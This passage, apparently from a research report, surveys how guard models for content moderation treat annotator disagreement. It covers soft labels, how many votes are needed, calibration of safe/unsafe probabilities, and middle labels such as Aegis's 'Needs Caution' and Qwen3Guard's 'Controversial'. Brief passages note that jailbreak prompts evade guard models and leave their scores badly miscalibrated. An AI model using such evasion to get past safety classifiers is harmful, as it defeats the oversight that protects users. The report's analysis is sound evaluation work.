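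Kohli also divides the Brier score into components. Reliability measures how far predictions are from the average vote share among items with similar predictions, and resolution measures how well the model separates items on which people voted differently. Of the 0.039 improvement from soft labels, 0.028 came from reliability and 0.011 from resolution. A good enough adjustment could in principle fix reliability without retraining, so Kohli's results may conflict less with those of Bisharat and colleagues than they seem to. Adjusting the temperature can't improve resolution, because that requires more information about each item.

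A developer whose software accepts only hard labels can still train on annotators' disagreement if the dataset's makers kept the individual votes. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures, each with about 50 human votes. One method used a single randomly drawn vote as each picture's label, with a new draw on every pass through the data. On average, this pushes the model in the same direction as training on the full vote shares. The two methods achieved almost identical accuracy (87%) and ECE (0.019), while majority labels gave an accuracy of 86% and an ECE of 0.070. When the researchers kept only five votes per picture, drawing single votes worked slightly better than using the shares.

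### How many annotators are enough?

The number of votes needed per item depends on what the votes are for. When Bisharat and colleagues fitted their calibration map to one randomly chosen vote per comment, the Brier score was 0.146, the same as with all five votes. Tao and colleagues also found that one vote per item was enough to fit a temperature. These adjustments have so few parameters that errors on single items cancel out over thousands of items. The vote must come from a random annotator, because a majority label leaves out the dissent.

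Training a whole model is different because the model can memorise the vote used for each item. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each randomly drawn vote for 50 passes instead of drawing a new one on each pass, the model's error on the vote shares (measured by cross-entropy) rose from 0.50 to 0.67.

Kohli trained models on different numbers of votes per item and measured how much of the full benefit of soft labels they gained. The full benefit is the gain from training on 100 votes per item for ChaosNLI and 58 for the DICES conversations. "Match" is the reduction in KL divergence. "Ranking" is the improvement in how closely the model's uncertainty follows the annotators' disagreement from item to item.

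| Votes per item | ChaosNLI, match | ChaosNLI, ranking | DICES, match | DICES, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

The match depends largely on how popular the leading label is, which can be estimated fairly well from three votes. As with HateXplain's panels of three, though, so few votes are a poor guide to how contested an item is. Kohli treats the DICES result as exploratory because the DICES and ChaosNLI tests differed in more than their subject, for example in the number of labels and dataset size.

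More votes also cost more. Annotators for Bisharat and colleagues' dataset earned 4.2 cents per comment, so five votes on all 106,618 comments cost about $22,000 in wages, and 20 votes would have cost about $90,000. It would be cheaper to collect one vote for most comments and many votes for a small test set, which developers need anyway to check how well a model matches the annotators.

### Do the decisions improve?

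Keeping annotators' disagreement hardly changes accuracy. Bisharat and colleagues compared 11 systems by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for mild, moderate and severe. The same model scored 0.696 when trained on vote shares and 0.685 when trained on majority labels. The five best systems all scored between 0.68 and 0.70, although their Brier scores differed widely. Temperature scaling can't improve accuracy because it doesn't change which label is most probable.

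Other studies have mostly found the same. Singh and colleagues' soft labels raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8% to 55.3% but made no clear difference on the other two datasets. Kohli found no significant change, and neither did Muhumuza and colleagues on contested HateXplain posts. Keeping the votes did not clearly change F1 in any of Bazaid and Zubiaga's 16 comparisons.

Training on vote shares didn't help with severe comments, which matter most to a platform. On the 487 severe comments, the majority-trained copy with the map had a slightly better Brier score (by about 0.006) than the copy trained on vote shares, and it scored better in six of the ten parts. It labelled 4.4% of all comments severe and the copy trained on vote shares labelled 3.5%, while the annotators rated 5.1% severe. Even if all their severe labels were correct, the copy trained on vote shares would find 69% of the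 severe comments and the majority-trained copy 86%.

Training on the votes may cause this. When most annotators called a comment severe, 27% of the dissenting votes were for mild, and a model that learns from those votes will give "severe" a lower probability. That may accurately predict how annotators would vote, but "severe" is then less often the most probable label. A platform could compensate by escalating any comment with, say, at least a 30% chance of being severe, and realistic probabilities make such a threshold easier to choose.

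Another possible use is to find comments that people would disagree about. Bisharat and colleagues counted a comment as contested if fewer than four of its five votes went to the same level, and about three-quarters of the comments were contested. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the model is more uncertain about a random contested comment than about a random clear one. The AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and the map didn't help. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, soft labels increased the AUC in seven of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.04.

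In Kohli's results on ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels and 0.49 with majority labels. On the Instagram comments it was only 0.12, or 0.14 after the map. Noise explains part of the difference, because five votes measure disagreement poorly. Kohli found that disagreement among 100 annotators had a correlation of 0.44 with disagreement among three, and 0.74 with disagreement among ten. If that also holds for Instagram comments, a model as good as Kohli's would show a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 against five votes. The Instagram models therefore seem worse at recognising contested items, unless the comments differ less in how contested they really are.

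Knowing which comments are contested might not improve a platform's decisions much. Bisharat and colleagues simulated sending 30% of the comments to human moderators and measured the model's accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was 77.0% when they sent the comments the model was least confident about, 75.0% when they sent those the five annotators had actually disagreed on most, and 77.2% when they combined the two rankings. When they sent half of the comments to moderators, the combined ranking did better than confidence alone (82.8% against 79.7%), but part of that advantage comes from removing the comments whose majority labels were least reliable, which makes the test easier.

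The predicted split of votes might instead help moderators. Three votes for moderate and two for severe may call for a different response than five votes for moderate, and a single label hides the difference. Bisharat and colleagues suggest using the model's confidence to choose comments for review, then showing moderators the predicted split. They haven't tested this with moderators, and they warn that seeing the split could bias people as easily as inform them.

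## Safe or unsafe only: binary guard models and their confidence scores

Most guard models learn from examples marked safe or unsafe, without severity levels or vote shares, and they classify each prompt or reply as safe or unsafe. Their developers may still think some cases are unclear. A guard model also produces a probability with its answer, and if that probability is reliable, it can indicate uncertainty without a third label.

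### Three ways to collect two labels

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's first guard model. The company's red team, which usually attacks models to find their weaknesses, labeled 13,997 prompts and responses under a written policy with six kinds of unsafe content. Some of the policy's rules are very clear-cut. For instance, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources is unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive. Inan and colleagues mention no "unsure" option and give no figure for agreement between labelers in their main text.

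The BeaverTails dataset (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, has much more information about its annotators. They judged each question and answer as a pair, so a pair with a harmful question could still be safe if the answer was good. A pair was labelled safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. In one category, "Controversial Topics, Politics", the guidelines count a strong opinion as unsafe and a balanced answer as safe. BeaverTails therefore has a rule for some material that another dataset might put in a middle category.

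In the larger version of BeaverTails, each exchange received about 3.3 labels from different people, who agreed 81.7% of the time. If that figure is for pairs of annotators, kappa is about 0.63, because 55% of labels were "unsafe" and chance alone would produce 51% agreement. Annotators also rated their confidence on a four-point scale, which records doubt separately from the label.

Ji and colleagues give no rule for settling split votes and may not have needed one. The dataset has 333,963 labelled exchanges, of which only 99,734 are distinct, so it apparently lists an exchange once for each label it received. An exchange that annotators disagreed about would then appear as both safe and unsafe, which is the simple way of keeping disagreement that Basile and colleagues describe.

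Annotators for WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, could answer "Unsure", but this wasn't kept as a label. For the test set, three people judged each of about 1,700 exchanges (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*). Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the response was. The researchers used the majority answer and removed items on which one person said harmful, one said not harmful and one was unsure, so the test set leaves out some of the most contested cases. The annotators had also passed a screening test that required at least 80% agreement with the researchers, which probably excluded some people with different views.

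GPT-4 labelled much of WildGuard's training data. When Rao and colleagues checked 500 of these items, its labels matched the human majority on 92% of prompts but only 82% of responses. A guard model trained on such labels learns partly from another model's predictions of what people would call harmful.

### Why developers prefer two labels

A guard model often has very little time to allow or block a message. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, a guard model that rechecks a reply after every sentence and stops it once the probability of harm passes a threshold. A human moderator can't review a partial reply while the user waits, so a middle label would need its own rule for whether to stop the reply.

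Two labels also make it easier to compare models. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested only the choice between safe and unsafe because guard models and benchmarks divide harm into different categories. Ratings on a finer scale need a cut-off before they can be compared with binary labels. When Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with a Microsoft tool that rates severity from 0 to 6, they tried every cut-off and kept the one with the best average precision on each dataset. The tool's results therefore depend on the cut-off, which its users would also have to choose.

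Annotators may find binary questions easier. During the first two weeks of BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues rejected every batch of labels, partly because annotators and researchers disagreed about inaccurate answers and topics such as gun control. Over two months, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers attribute much of the rise to replacing one broad judgement with yes/no questions about specific harms. But the narrower focus of the questions and the annotators' added practice could also explain the rise, so it doesn't show that two answer options are better than three.

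The best argument for two labels is that a probability is more flexible than a middle category, which a developer can only block (strict mode) or allow (loose mode) as a whole. Suppose a guard model gives a story about a poisoning a 40% chance of being unsafe. An app for children that blocks everything above 20% would block the story, while a tool for novelists that allows everything below 80% would allow it. Both could change their thresholds later without collecting new labels.

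Research on guard models still mostly uses two labels. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) describe existing guard models as choosing between safe and unsafe, which is true of most of the models they tested, including Meta's Llama Guard 4. One exception is Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which also has a "Controversial" label. Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, has two labels, as does ResponseGuard.

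### From two words to a probability

A guard model built on a language model writes its verdict as a word. To choose the word, it first calculates a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Researchers usually take the logits for "safe" and "unsafe", ignore all the others, and convert the two into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

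Some models answer "yes" or "no" instead, but the calculation is the same. The probability of "unsafe" depends only on the difference between the two logits. It is 50% if they are equal, 88% if the logit for "unsafe" is higher by 2, and 98% if it is higher by 4.

Temperature scaling shrinks or stretches the difference between the "safe" and "unsafe" logits, but with only two labels it doesn't change which of two texts has the higher probability of being unsafe. So a platform that picks its threshold by testing on its own traffic could make the same decisions with or without temperature scaling. Calibration matters more to a platform that picks a threshold in advance or wants to know what a 90% score means.

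Lek and colleagues found that a guard model can rank responses well even when its probabilities are badly calibrated. They measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which covers all possible thresholds and is 1 for a perfect ranking. On the SafeRLHF benchmark, the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma had an AUPRC of 0.91, but its F1 was only 0.26 at a threshold of 50%. About half the responses in that benchmark are unsafe, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of about 0.67. ShieldGemma ranked most of the unsafe responses near the top but gave them probabilities below 50%.

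### Overconfidence in nine guard models

Liu and colleagues ran the main calibration study of the guard models available in 2024. They used twelve benchmarks to test nine models, including two Aegis models whose training data had a "Needs Caution" label. Six of the nine can judge both prompts and responses, and the other three judge only responses.

No model had an average ECE below 10%. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% on prompts, so a developer couldn't use one benchmark to judge how far to trust its probabilities on another.

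Several models were overconfident. On WildGuard's test prompts, most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The Aegis models and MD-Judge did not show this pattern. The Aegis models still had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 22% on prompts, but a high ECE can also come from too little confidence.

When the Llama Guard models made mistakes, they mostly labeled harmful content safe. On BeaverTails, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 4% of the safe ones. A platform that reviewed only the model's low-confidence verdicts would probably overlook many of those mistakes.

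Some of these mistakes may be differences in policy. BeaverTails counts strong political opinions as unsafe, while the original Llama Guard's six categories don't cover them. If Llama Guard labels such an answer safe with high confidence, it could be right under its own policy, yet the label could raise its ECE on BeaverTails. Inan and colleagues' results also suggest that policy matters. Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.95 on prompts from Meta's test set but 0.63 on ToxicChat, which uses a different definition of harm, although the prompts differed too. Liu and colleagues' figures therefore show how far to trust a model's score under somebody else's policy, a harder test than calibration under its own.

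All the models did worse on jailbreak prompts, which are disguised to get around a chatbot's safety training. For the six models that classify both prompts and responses, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 51% on jailbreak prompts and 20% on the responses to them.

Another experiment suggests that Llama Guard 3's safety score for a response partly reflects the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbot responses with a single space and asked the Llama Guard models to judge the blank responses. An empty response can't be harmful, but Llama Guard 3 gave it a 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt and only 16% after an unsafe one.

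### Two attempts to correct the scores

Liu and colleagues tried correcting the probabilities without retraining the models. For temperature scaling, they fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used that temperature on every benchmark. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. This method gives the model an input with no content, such as a space, and treats the resulting probabilities as the model's bias. It then divides each label's probability by that label's bias and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

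The table shows average ECE for five of the nine models.

| Guard model | Prompts: original | Prompts: temperature | Prompts: contextual | Responses: original | Responses: temperature | Responses: contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
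| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, by at most about three points. The exception was MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident before scaling. Contextual calibration helped five of the six models on prompts, also by three points at most, but worsened calibration on responses for seven of the nine. Liu and colleagues call it "impressively effective" for prompts, which seems overstated for these benchmarks. Contextual calibration helped more on jailbreak prompts, lowering the average ECE from 51% to 44%.

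WildGuard shows how contextual calibration can fail. It gives a prompt containing only a space a 99.5% chance of being safe, which is sensible, but the method treats this as a bias. The correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200, so a prompt with a 1% chance of being unsafe ends up with 67%. On two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, the correction reduced WildGuard's ECE to almost zero. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where most prompts are safe, it raised the ECE from 34% to 59%.

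Fitting the temperature on a few labelled examples from the same source as the test prompts helped more. When Liu and colleagues used 100 examples from WildGuard's training data, Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuard's test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%. The temperature from XSTest had reduced it only to 26.0%. A platform could label 100 of its own messages with little effort, but 19.9% is still a large error.

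### Are newer guard models better calibrated?

Some guard models give well-calibrated confidence scores, according to the researchers who built them. LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It calculates the probability from the difference between the two results, rather than by predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe". Every hidden word contributes, so one alarming phrase should have less influence. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several guard models a little at a time and found that the others often jumped to near-certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", while LLaDA-Guard's probability changed more gradually.

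LLaDA-Guard also had the best average F1, narrowly ahead of WildGuard (84.9 against 84.8). Its better calibration is weak evidence on whether two labels are better than three, because LLaDA-Guard also differs from Qwen3Guard in architecture and training data. But it does show that a developer can improve calibration without adding a label.

Na reports an expected calibration error of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. Na also examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. The reasoning usually determines the answer before such a model writes its verdict. These scores are nearly useless for setting a threshold. When Na allowed the model to flag only 1% of safe content, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

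ResponseGuard's scores were more useful for deciding what to review. When Na set aside the least confident half of cases, the error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Despite its good calibration, ResponseGuard interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies when it checked them sentence by sentence with a threshold of 50%. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so a threshold that suits a single check may be too low for repeated ones.

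Two other papers trained guard models in ways that improved calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained Llama Guard models to respond consistently to different wordings, and reports that this reduced their ECE on BeaverTails by 35% to 40%. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard model decided the cases it was confident about and handed off the rest to a person or a stronger model. Without calibration training, a threshold that had worked in development would have made it hand off most cases in unfamiliar settings, such as judging the actions of AI agents. The threshold worked better in those settings after the training.

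These studies used different models and mixtures of benchmarks, so their ECE figures can't be ranked against each other or against those of Liu and colleagues. Calibration has probably improved in the best new models, but a developer should still test it on local data. When annotators disagree, ECE measured against a single label per item also has the weakness that Baan and colleagues identified.

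### What "70% unsafe" does not mean

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't measure severity. Suppose a platform bans both insults and instructions for making explosives. A guard model might give a mild insult a 99% chance of being unsafe and a vague question about mixing chemicals a 40% chance. If helping with an explosive is 100 times as bad as showing an insult, the question's expected harm is about 40 times the insult's, yet a 50% threshold would block the insult and allow the question. The platform also needs an estimate of severity, since the probability of a violation is only weakly related to how serious it is.

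The probability also doesn't show how many people would object. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 messages a 70% chance of being unsafe, about 70 of them will have an "unsafe" label. People might agree about every message, while the model can't separate the harmful ones from the rest. Or people might be divided over all 100. The probability is the same in both cases, but better training could help only in the first.

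A model's confidence scores also depend on how its dataset combines annotators' labels. If 80% of all possible annotators would call a message harmful, a single annotator will do so 80% of the time, but the majority of a panel of three will do so 90% of the time. A model calibrated to majority votes, like those in WildGuard's test set, would therefore overstate how many people object to the message. If a dataset has one row per annotator, as BeaverTails appears to, the model's average probability could match the share of annotators who object. But that share would reflect only BeaverTails' 70 or so annotators, who had similar cultural backgrounds, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge.

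## "Needs Caution": one middle label, two guard models in NVIDIA's Aegis

Liu and colleagues' calibration study covers nine guard models, two of which NVIDIA trained from the same base model on the same texts, its Aegis dataset. Annotators of that dataset could label a conversation "Needs Caution". NVIDIA counted this middle category as unsafe when training Aegis Defensive (strict mode) and as safe when training Aegis Permissive (loose mode). Little else differs between the two models, so comparing them shows fairly directly how the choice of mode affects a classifier.

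### Several kinds of doubt under one label

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) added the "Needs Caution" label in *AEGIS* to keep ambiguous messages from being labeled unsafe and therefore blocked. Developers could decide later whether to block or answer them.

The prompts came from Anthropic's public harmlessness dataset, and the language model Mistral wrote the replies. A team of 12 annotators, all living in the United States, labelled each conversation as a whole, giving it at least three labels. The options were safe, Needs Caution and 13 unsafe categories, including "Other". The published counts list 10,085 entries as safe, 12,587 as unsafe and 3,461 (13%) as Needs Caution. The share of unsafe entries is therefore 48% in loose mode, which counts Needs Caution as safe, and 61% in strict mode, which counts it as unsafe.

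Annotators agreed about 74% of the time. If this means two annotators chose the same label from safe, unsafe and Needs Caution, kappa would be about 0.57, close to the figures for WildGuard's test set. Ghosh and colleagues give no separate figure for Needs Caution, so we can't tell how consistently annotators used it.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which expands the dataset, repeats the original instructions. Annotators should choose Needs Caution "if you are not sure whether it is toxic or not", as with "Off-course you want to hurt me!", or if they are confused about the right label because "the given context is not sufficient". The label therefore mixes personal doubt with missing context. It could even cover a text that is plainly harmful but hard to place in one of the unsafe categories.

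The prompt for both guard models includes a policy that gives Needs Caution another meaning. The policy lists it among the kinds of content to avoid and describes it partly as text that is toxic, immoral or against social norms. An annotator could be quite certain that a text fits this description. Permissive was therefore trained on a policy that forbids such content, with labels that mark the content as safe.

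### The same texts with opposite mappings

NVIDIA trained both models from the original Llama Guard on the same 11,000 conversations. If Needs Caution was as common in those conversations as in the full dataset, about 1,450 labels differed between the two models' training sets. The table compares the models on the Aegis test set and on two outside benchmarks, OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat.

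| Model | Aegis: F1 | Aegis: AUPRC | OpenAI: F1 | OpenAI: AUPRC | ToxicChat: F1 | ToxicChat: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard | 0.62 | 0.930 | 0.76 | 0.845 | 0.58 | 0.664 |
| Defensive | 0.85 | 0.941 | 0.68 | 0.844 | 0.64 | 0.699 |
| Permissive | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.77 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.703 |

F1 differs by up to 0.09 between Defensive and Permissive, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures only ranking, differs by at most 0.004. The mapping seems to have had roughly the same effect as raising a model's logit for "unsafe" by the same amount for every text, which would make the model flag more texts but rank them in the same order.

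A lower bar for flagging also explains why Defensive wins on the Aegis test set but loses on OpenAI's and ToxicChat. About two-thirds of the Aegis set counts as unsafe, so extra flags usually land on unsafe conversations. Only 31% of OpenAI's set and 13% of ToxicChat are unsafe, so extra flags more often land on harmless messages. The mapping hardly mattered for clearly dangerous requests. On a benchmark of 100 such prompts, Defensive caught all 100, Permissive 98 and the original Llama Guard 87.

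One reason for caution about the ranking is that AUPRC isn't very sensitive to the ambiguous conversations, which make up 12% of the Aegis test set. A model that ranked all the clearly unsafe conversations first but couldn't tell ambiguous ones from safe ones would still have an AUPRC of about 0.96. The two models could therefore rank ambiguous conversations somewhat differently without much effect on the score.

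The training also used a low learning rate and adjusted few parameters. It raised AUPRC on Aegis by only 0.011 over the original Llama Guard, but raised F1 by 0.14 or 0.23. More intensive training might have taught the two models to rank ambiguous texts differently.

### How the test counted ambiguous conversations

The Aegis test set contains 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 ambiguous conversations. Ghosh and colleagues don't explain how they scored the ambiguous ones. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) report in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* that the evaluation always treated them as unsafe. Their source is a personal communication from Christopher Parisien, one of the Aegis researchers.

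This rule matches Defensive's training and contradicts Permissive's. A model that followed the permissive mapping perfectly would flag all 639 unsafe conversations and nothing else. It would miss the 148 ambiguous ones, so its recall would be 81% and its F1 0.90. The scoring rule alone would therefore lower its F1 by 0.10, about as much as the actual gap of 0.09 between the two models. If the test had counted ambiguous conversations as safe, a perfect Defensive model would have lost the same amount.

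A trivial baseline that flags every conversation would get an F1 of 0.79, because 787 of the 1,199 conversations are counted as unsafe. Defensive's F1 of 0.85 is modestly better than that, and Permissive's 0.76 is worse.

Zheng and colleagues removed the Needs Caution conversations from both their training and test data. Their guard model, a BERT-family model with 67 million parameters, scored an F1 of 0.89. They compare this with the published Aegis scores and conclude that their model performs on par with much larger ones. But the larger models also had to classify the ambiguous conversations, so the comparison favours the small one.

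### Calibration follows the mix of the benchmark

In Liu and colleagues' study, Defensive had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 22.7% on prompts and 26.1% on responses, compared with 22.0% and 19.4% for Permissive. ECE differed widely between benchmarks, which the table lists by their share of unsafe items. The "adjusted" column gives Defensive's ECE after contextual calibration, which treats a model's verdict on a blank input as its bias and cancels it.

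| Benchmark | Unsafe items | Defensive | Defensive, adjusted | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 13% | 20.5% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| OpenAI moderation prompts | 31% | 30.2% | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| WildGuard prompts | 44% | 8.0% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| XSTest prompts | 44% | 23.5% | 16.3% | 18.6% |
| Aegis prompts | 65% | 16.4% | 22.0% | 22.6% |
| SimpleSafetyTests prompts | 100% | 9.7% | 17.7% | 16.5% |
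| HarmBench prompts | 100% | 50.5% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| WildGuard responses | 17% | 29.3% | 16.3% | 15.2% |
| HarmBench responses | 45% | 26.1% | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| SafeRLHF responses | 50% | 30.9% | 24.3% | 25.6% |
| BeaverTails responses | 55% | 18.1% | 17.8% | 18.6% |

Permissive is better calibrated on prompt benchmarks where a third or less of the items are unsafe, and Defensive is better on those where most are. On the two prompt benchmarks with 44% unsafe items, each model is better calibrated on one. Permissive's lower average calibration error on responses may partly reflect the choice of benchmarks, since none of the four has a large unsafe majority. So the figures don't show that either mapping gives better calibration in general. Both models did very badly on HarmBench prompts, some of which ask for copyrighted text, a risk outside Aegis's main categories.

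The adjusted column is the best evidence that the mapping mainly shifted the threshold. Given a blank prompt, Defensive assigns "unsafe" a probability of 71% and Permissive 47%, so Defensive's odds are 2.7 times as high. Contextual calibration divides all of Defensive's odds by the same number. This correction reduced the largest gap between the two models' ECEs from 14.5 points to 2.3 across the 11 benchmarks. Models with the same ECE can still make different predictions, but such a close match on every benchmark is unlikely to be a coincidence.

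Temperature scaling helped Defensive less. It lowered the model's average ECE on responses to 24.2%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 19.0%. This makes sense because a new temperature can't move a model's 50% threshold.

If the factor of 2.7 applied to every text, flagging with Defensive at 50% would be the same as flagging with Permissive at 27%. But the factor varies somewhat, and for the one-word prompt "unsafe", Defensive's odds were only 1.9 times Permissive's.

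### Choosing between the models automatically

Ghosh and colleagues also designed a system that learns from feedback which guard model to use. It combines Defensive, Permissive and a much larger model that NVIDIA also trained in strict mode. All three start with a weight of 1. For each message, the system draws one model at random, in proportion to the weights, and uses its verdict. When feedback arrives, for example from a company's compliance team, the system multiplies each model's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η controls how fast the system learns. With η at 0.05 and a loss of 1 for each mistake, a model that makes 100 more mistakes than another ends up with less than 1% of the other's weight.

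The researchers simulated this on OpenAI's moderation prompts, using GPT-4 to supply the feedback, and the system gradually approached the performance of the best single model. A company therefore wouldn't have to choose strict or loose mode in advance. But if Defensive and Permissive differ mainly in their thresholds, the company could probably use the same feedback to adjust one model's threshold, which would take less computation than running several models. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't train a model on labels from annotators who had only two options, so their experiment compares two ways of collapsing the middle category but can't show whether having that category helped.

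Having two ready-made models is still useful for developers who see only a guard model's written verdict and not its probabilities. NVIDIA chose Defensive for the guardrail around Cosmos, its family of video-generating models, and combined it with a keyword blocklist and a filter for unsafe video frames.

### Aegis 2.0 counts the label as safe

The 2025 version of the dataset has 34,248 samples, and people labelled 29,048 of them. Needs Caution was the majority label for 3,840 of those, again 13%. Ghosh and colleagues again report 74% agreement and a total of 86,736 labels. That total is slightly under three labels per human-labelled sample, so they probably carried both figures over from the first version.

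To make training labels, Aegis reduced each annotator's choice to safe, unsafe or Needs Caution and took the majority. A conversation is labeled Needs Caution only when most of its annotators chose that label, so, like "Unsure" in DICES, the label doesn't cover most conversations on which confident annotators disagree.

The researchers then counted Needs Caution as safe in all their experiments and left the strict version for future work. They argue that the right mapping depends on the product, since users of a gaming chatbot would tolerate more dark humour than users of a business tool. This is a good reason to treat mildly offensive material differently in different products, but a weaker one when the context is missing. "Off-course you want to hurt me!" might be a line from a game or a message from someone in danger, and knowing that players tolerate dark humour doesn't help to decide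 which.

A strict version would also need new labels for the responses in Needs Caution conversations. Annotators judged whole conversations, but the new guard model has to rate the prompt and the response separately. If the annotators labeled a conversation safe, the researchers applied that label to both. If they labeled it unsafe, the researchers applied that label to the prompt and used a jury of three language models to label the response, because the chatbot might have refused a harmful request. Under the loose mapping, the response in a Needs Caution conversation is automatically labeled safe. Under a strict mapping, the jury would have to label it, and its only options are safe and unsafe.

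The new mapping also makes scores hard to compare across versions. The 2025 guard model has an F1 of 0.87 for prompts on its own test set, compared with Defensive's 0.85 on the earlier one. But the earlier test counted ambiguous conversations as unsafe, while the newer one apparently counts them as safe.

The researchers also changed how they scored "Needs Caution" as a model output. In the 2024 jailbreak tests, they counted an attack as caught if the model answered "Needs Caution". In 2025, when they tested how well the new model predicted categories, they accepted that answer as correct for harmless text.

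### The label in later Nemotron models

NVIDIA has since renamed Aegis 2.0 the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, and its newer guard models still use the Aegis categories. NVIDIA's description of *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety*, which was trained on Aegis 2.0, lists "needs caution" separately from the safe category and the unsafe ones. But the prompt for the 2025 Aegis model includes Needs Caution as the 13th item in a list of unsafe content categories, even though the training labels count it as safe.

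The prompt for NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* has the same list. The model is instructed to give a safe or unsafe rating, then list the violated categories if anything is unsafe. A model that follows this format can output Needs Caution only with an "unsafe" rating, so it cannot mark content as allowed but requiring care. NVIDIA's *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b* was trained on the renamed dataset and rates prompts and responses only as harmful or unharmful.

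The most recent of these models, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* from March 2026, accepts images as well as text. It keeps the Aegis 2.0 categories, but it labels each prompt or response either safe or unsafe, with an optional list of violated categories. A developer who wants it to be more or less cautious would have to adjust the threshold on the model's probabilities, because there is no middle verdict to treat as safe or unsafe.

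## "Controversial": how Qwen3Guard builds and uses a third label

Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", similar to "Needs Caution" in NVIDIA's Aegis dataset. Annotators assigned "Needs Caution" directly, but most "Controversial" examples come from disagreements between two models. Users can switch Qwen3Guard between strict and loose modes at any time, whereas NVIDIA trained a separate model for each mode.

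*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of Qwen3Guard. One reads a whole prompt or response and writes a verdict, and the other classifies a response token by token while a chatbot is still writing it. Both are available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters (0.6B, 4B and 8B).

### What "Controversial" is supposed to mean

Zhao and colleagues define the three labels as follows:

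- Unsafe content is generally considered harmful in most scenarios.
- Controversial content may be harmful or not depending on the context, or different applications may disagree about it.
- Safe content is generally considered safe in most scenarios.

Qwen3Guard calls its labels severity levels, but its definition of "Controversial" covers missing context and differences in policy, not how bad the harm is.

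The instructions given to the model before each verdict define the label differently. A prompt is controversial if it contains nothing explicitly prohibited but someone could misread it, misuse it or exploit it to get unsafe content. A response is controversial if it isn't explicitly harmful but could become risky or offensive with another audience or in another context. Even an ordinary chemistry question that every platform would allow might count as a controversial prompt, because someone could misuse the answer.

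### Turning conflicts between models into labels

The training set has more than 1.19 million examples, including human-labelled and synthetic ones. For examples without labels, the researchers combined votes from several Qwen models. The resulting labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. Few examples were controversial, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the category's ambiguity.

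They found a way to produce more of them by changing the mix of training examples. In early experiments, they compared a model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples with one trained on twice as many safe ones. The second model was more permissive and moved some borderline test items from unsafe to safe. The researchers used this effect in four steps:

1. They split the training data into two halves, A and B.
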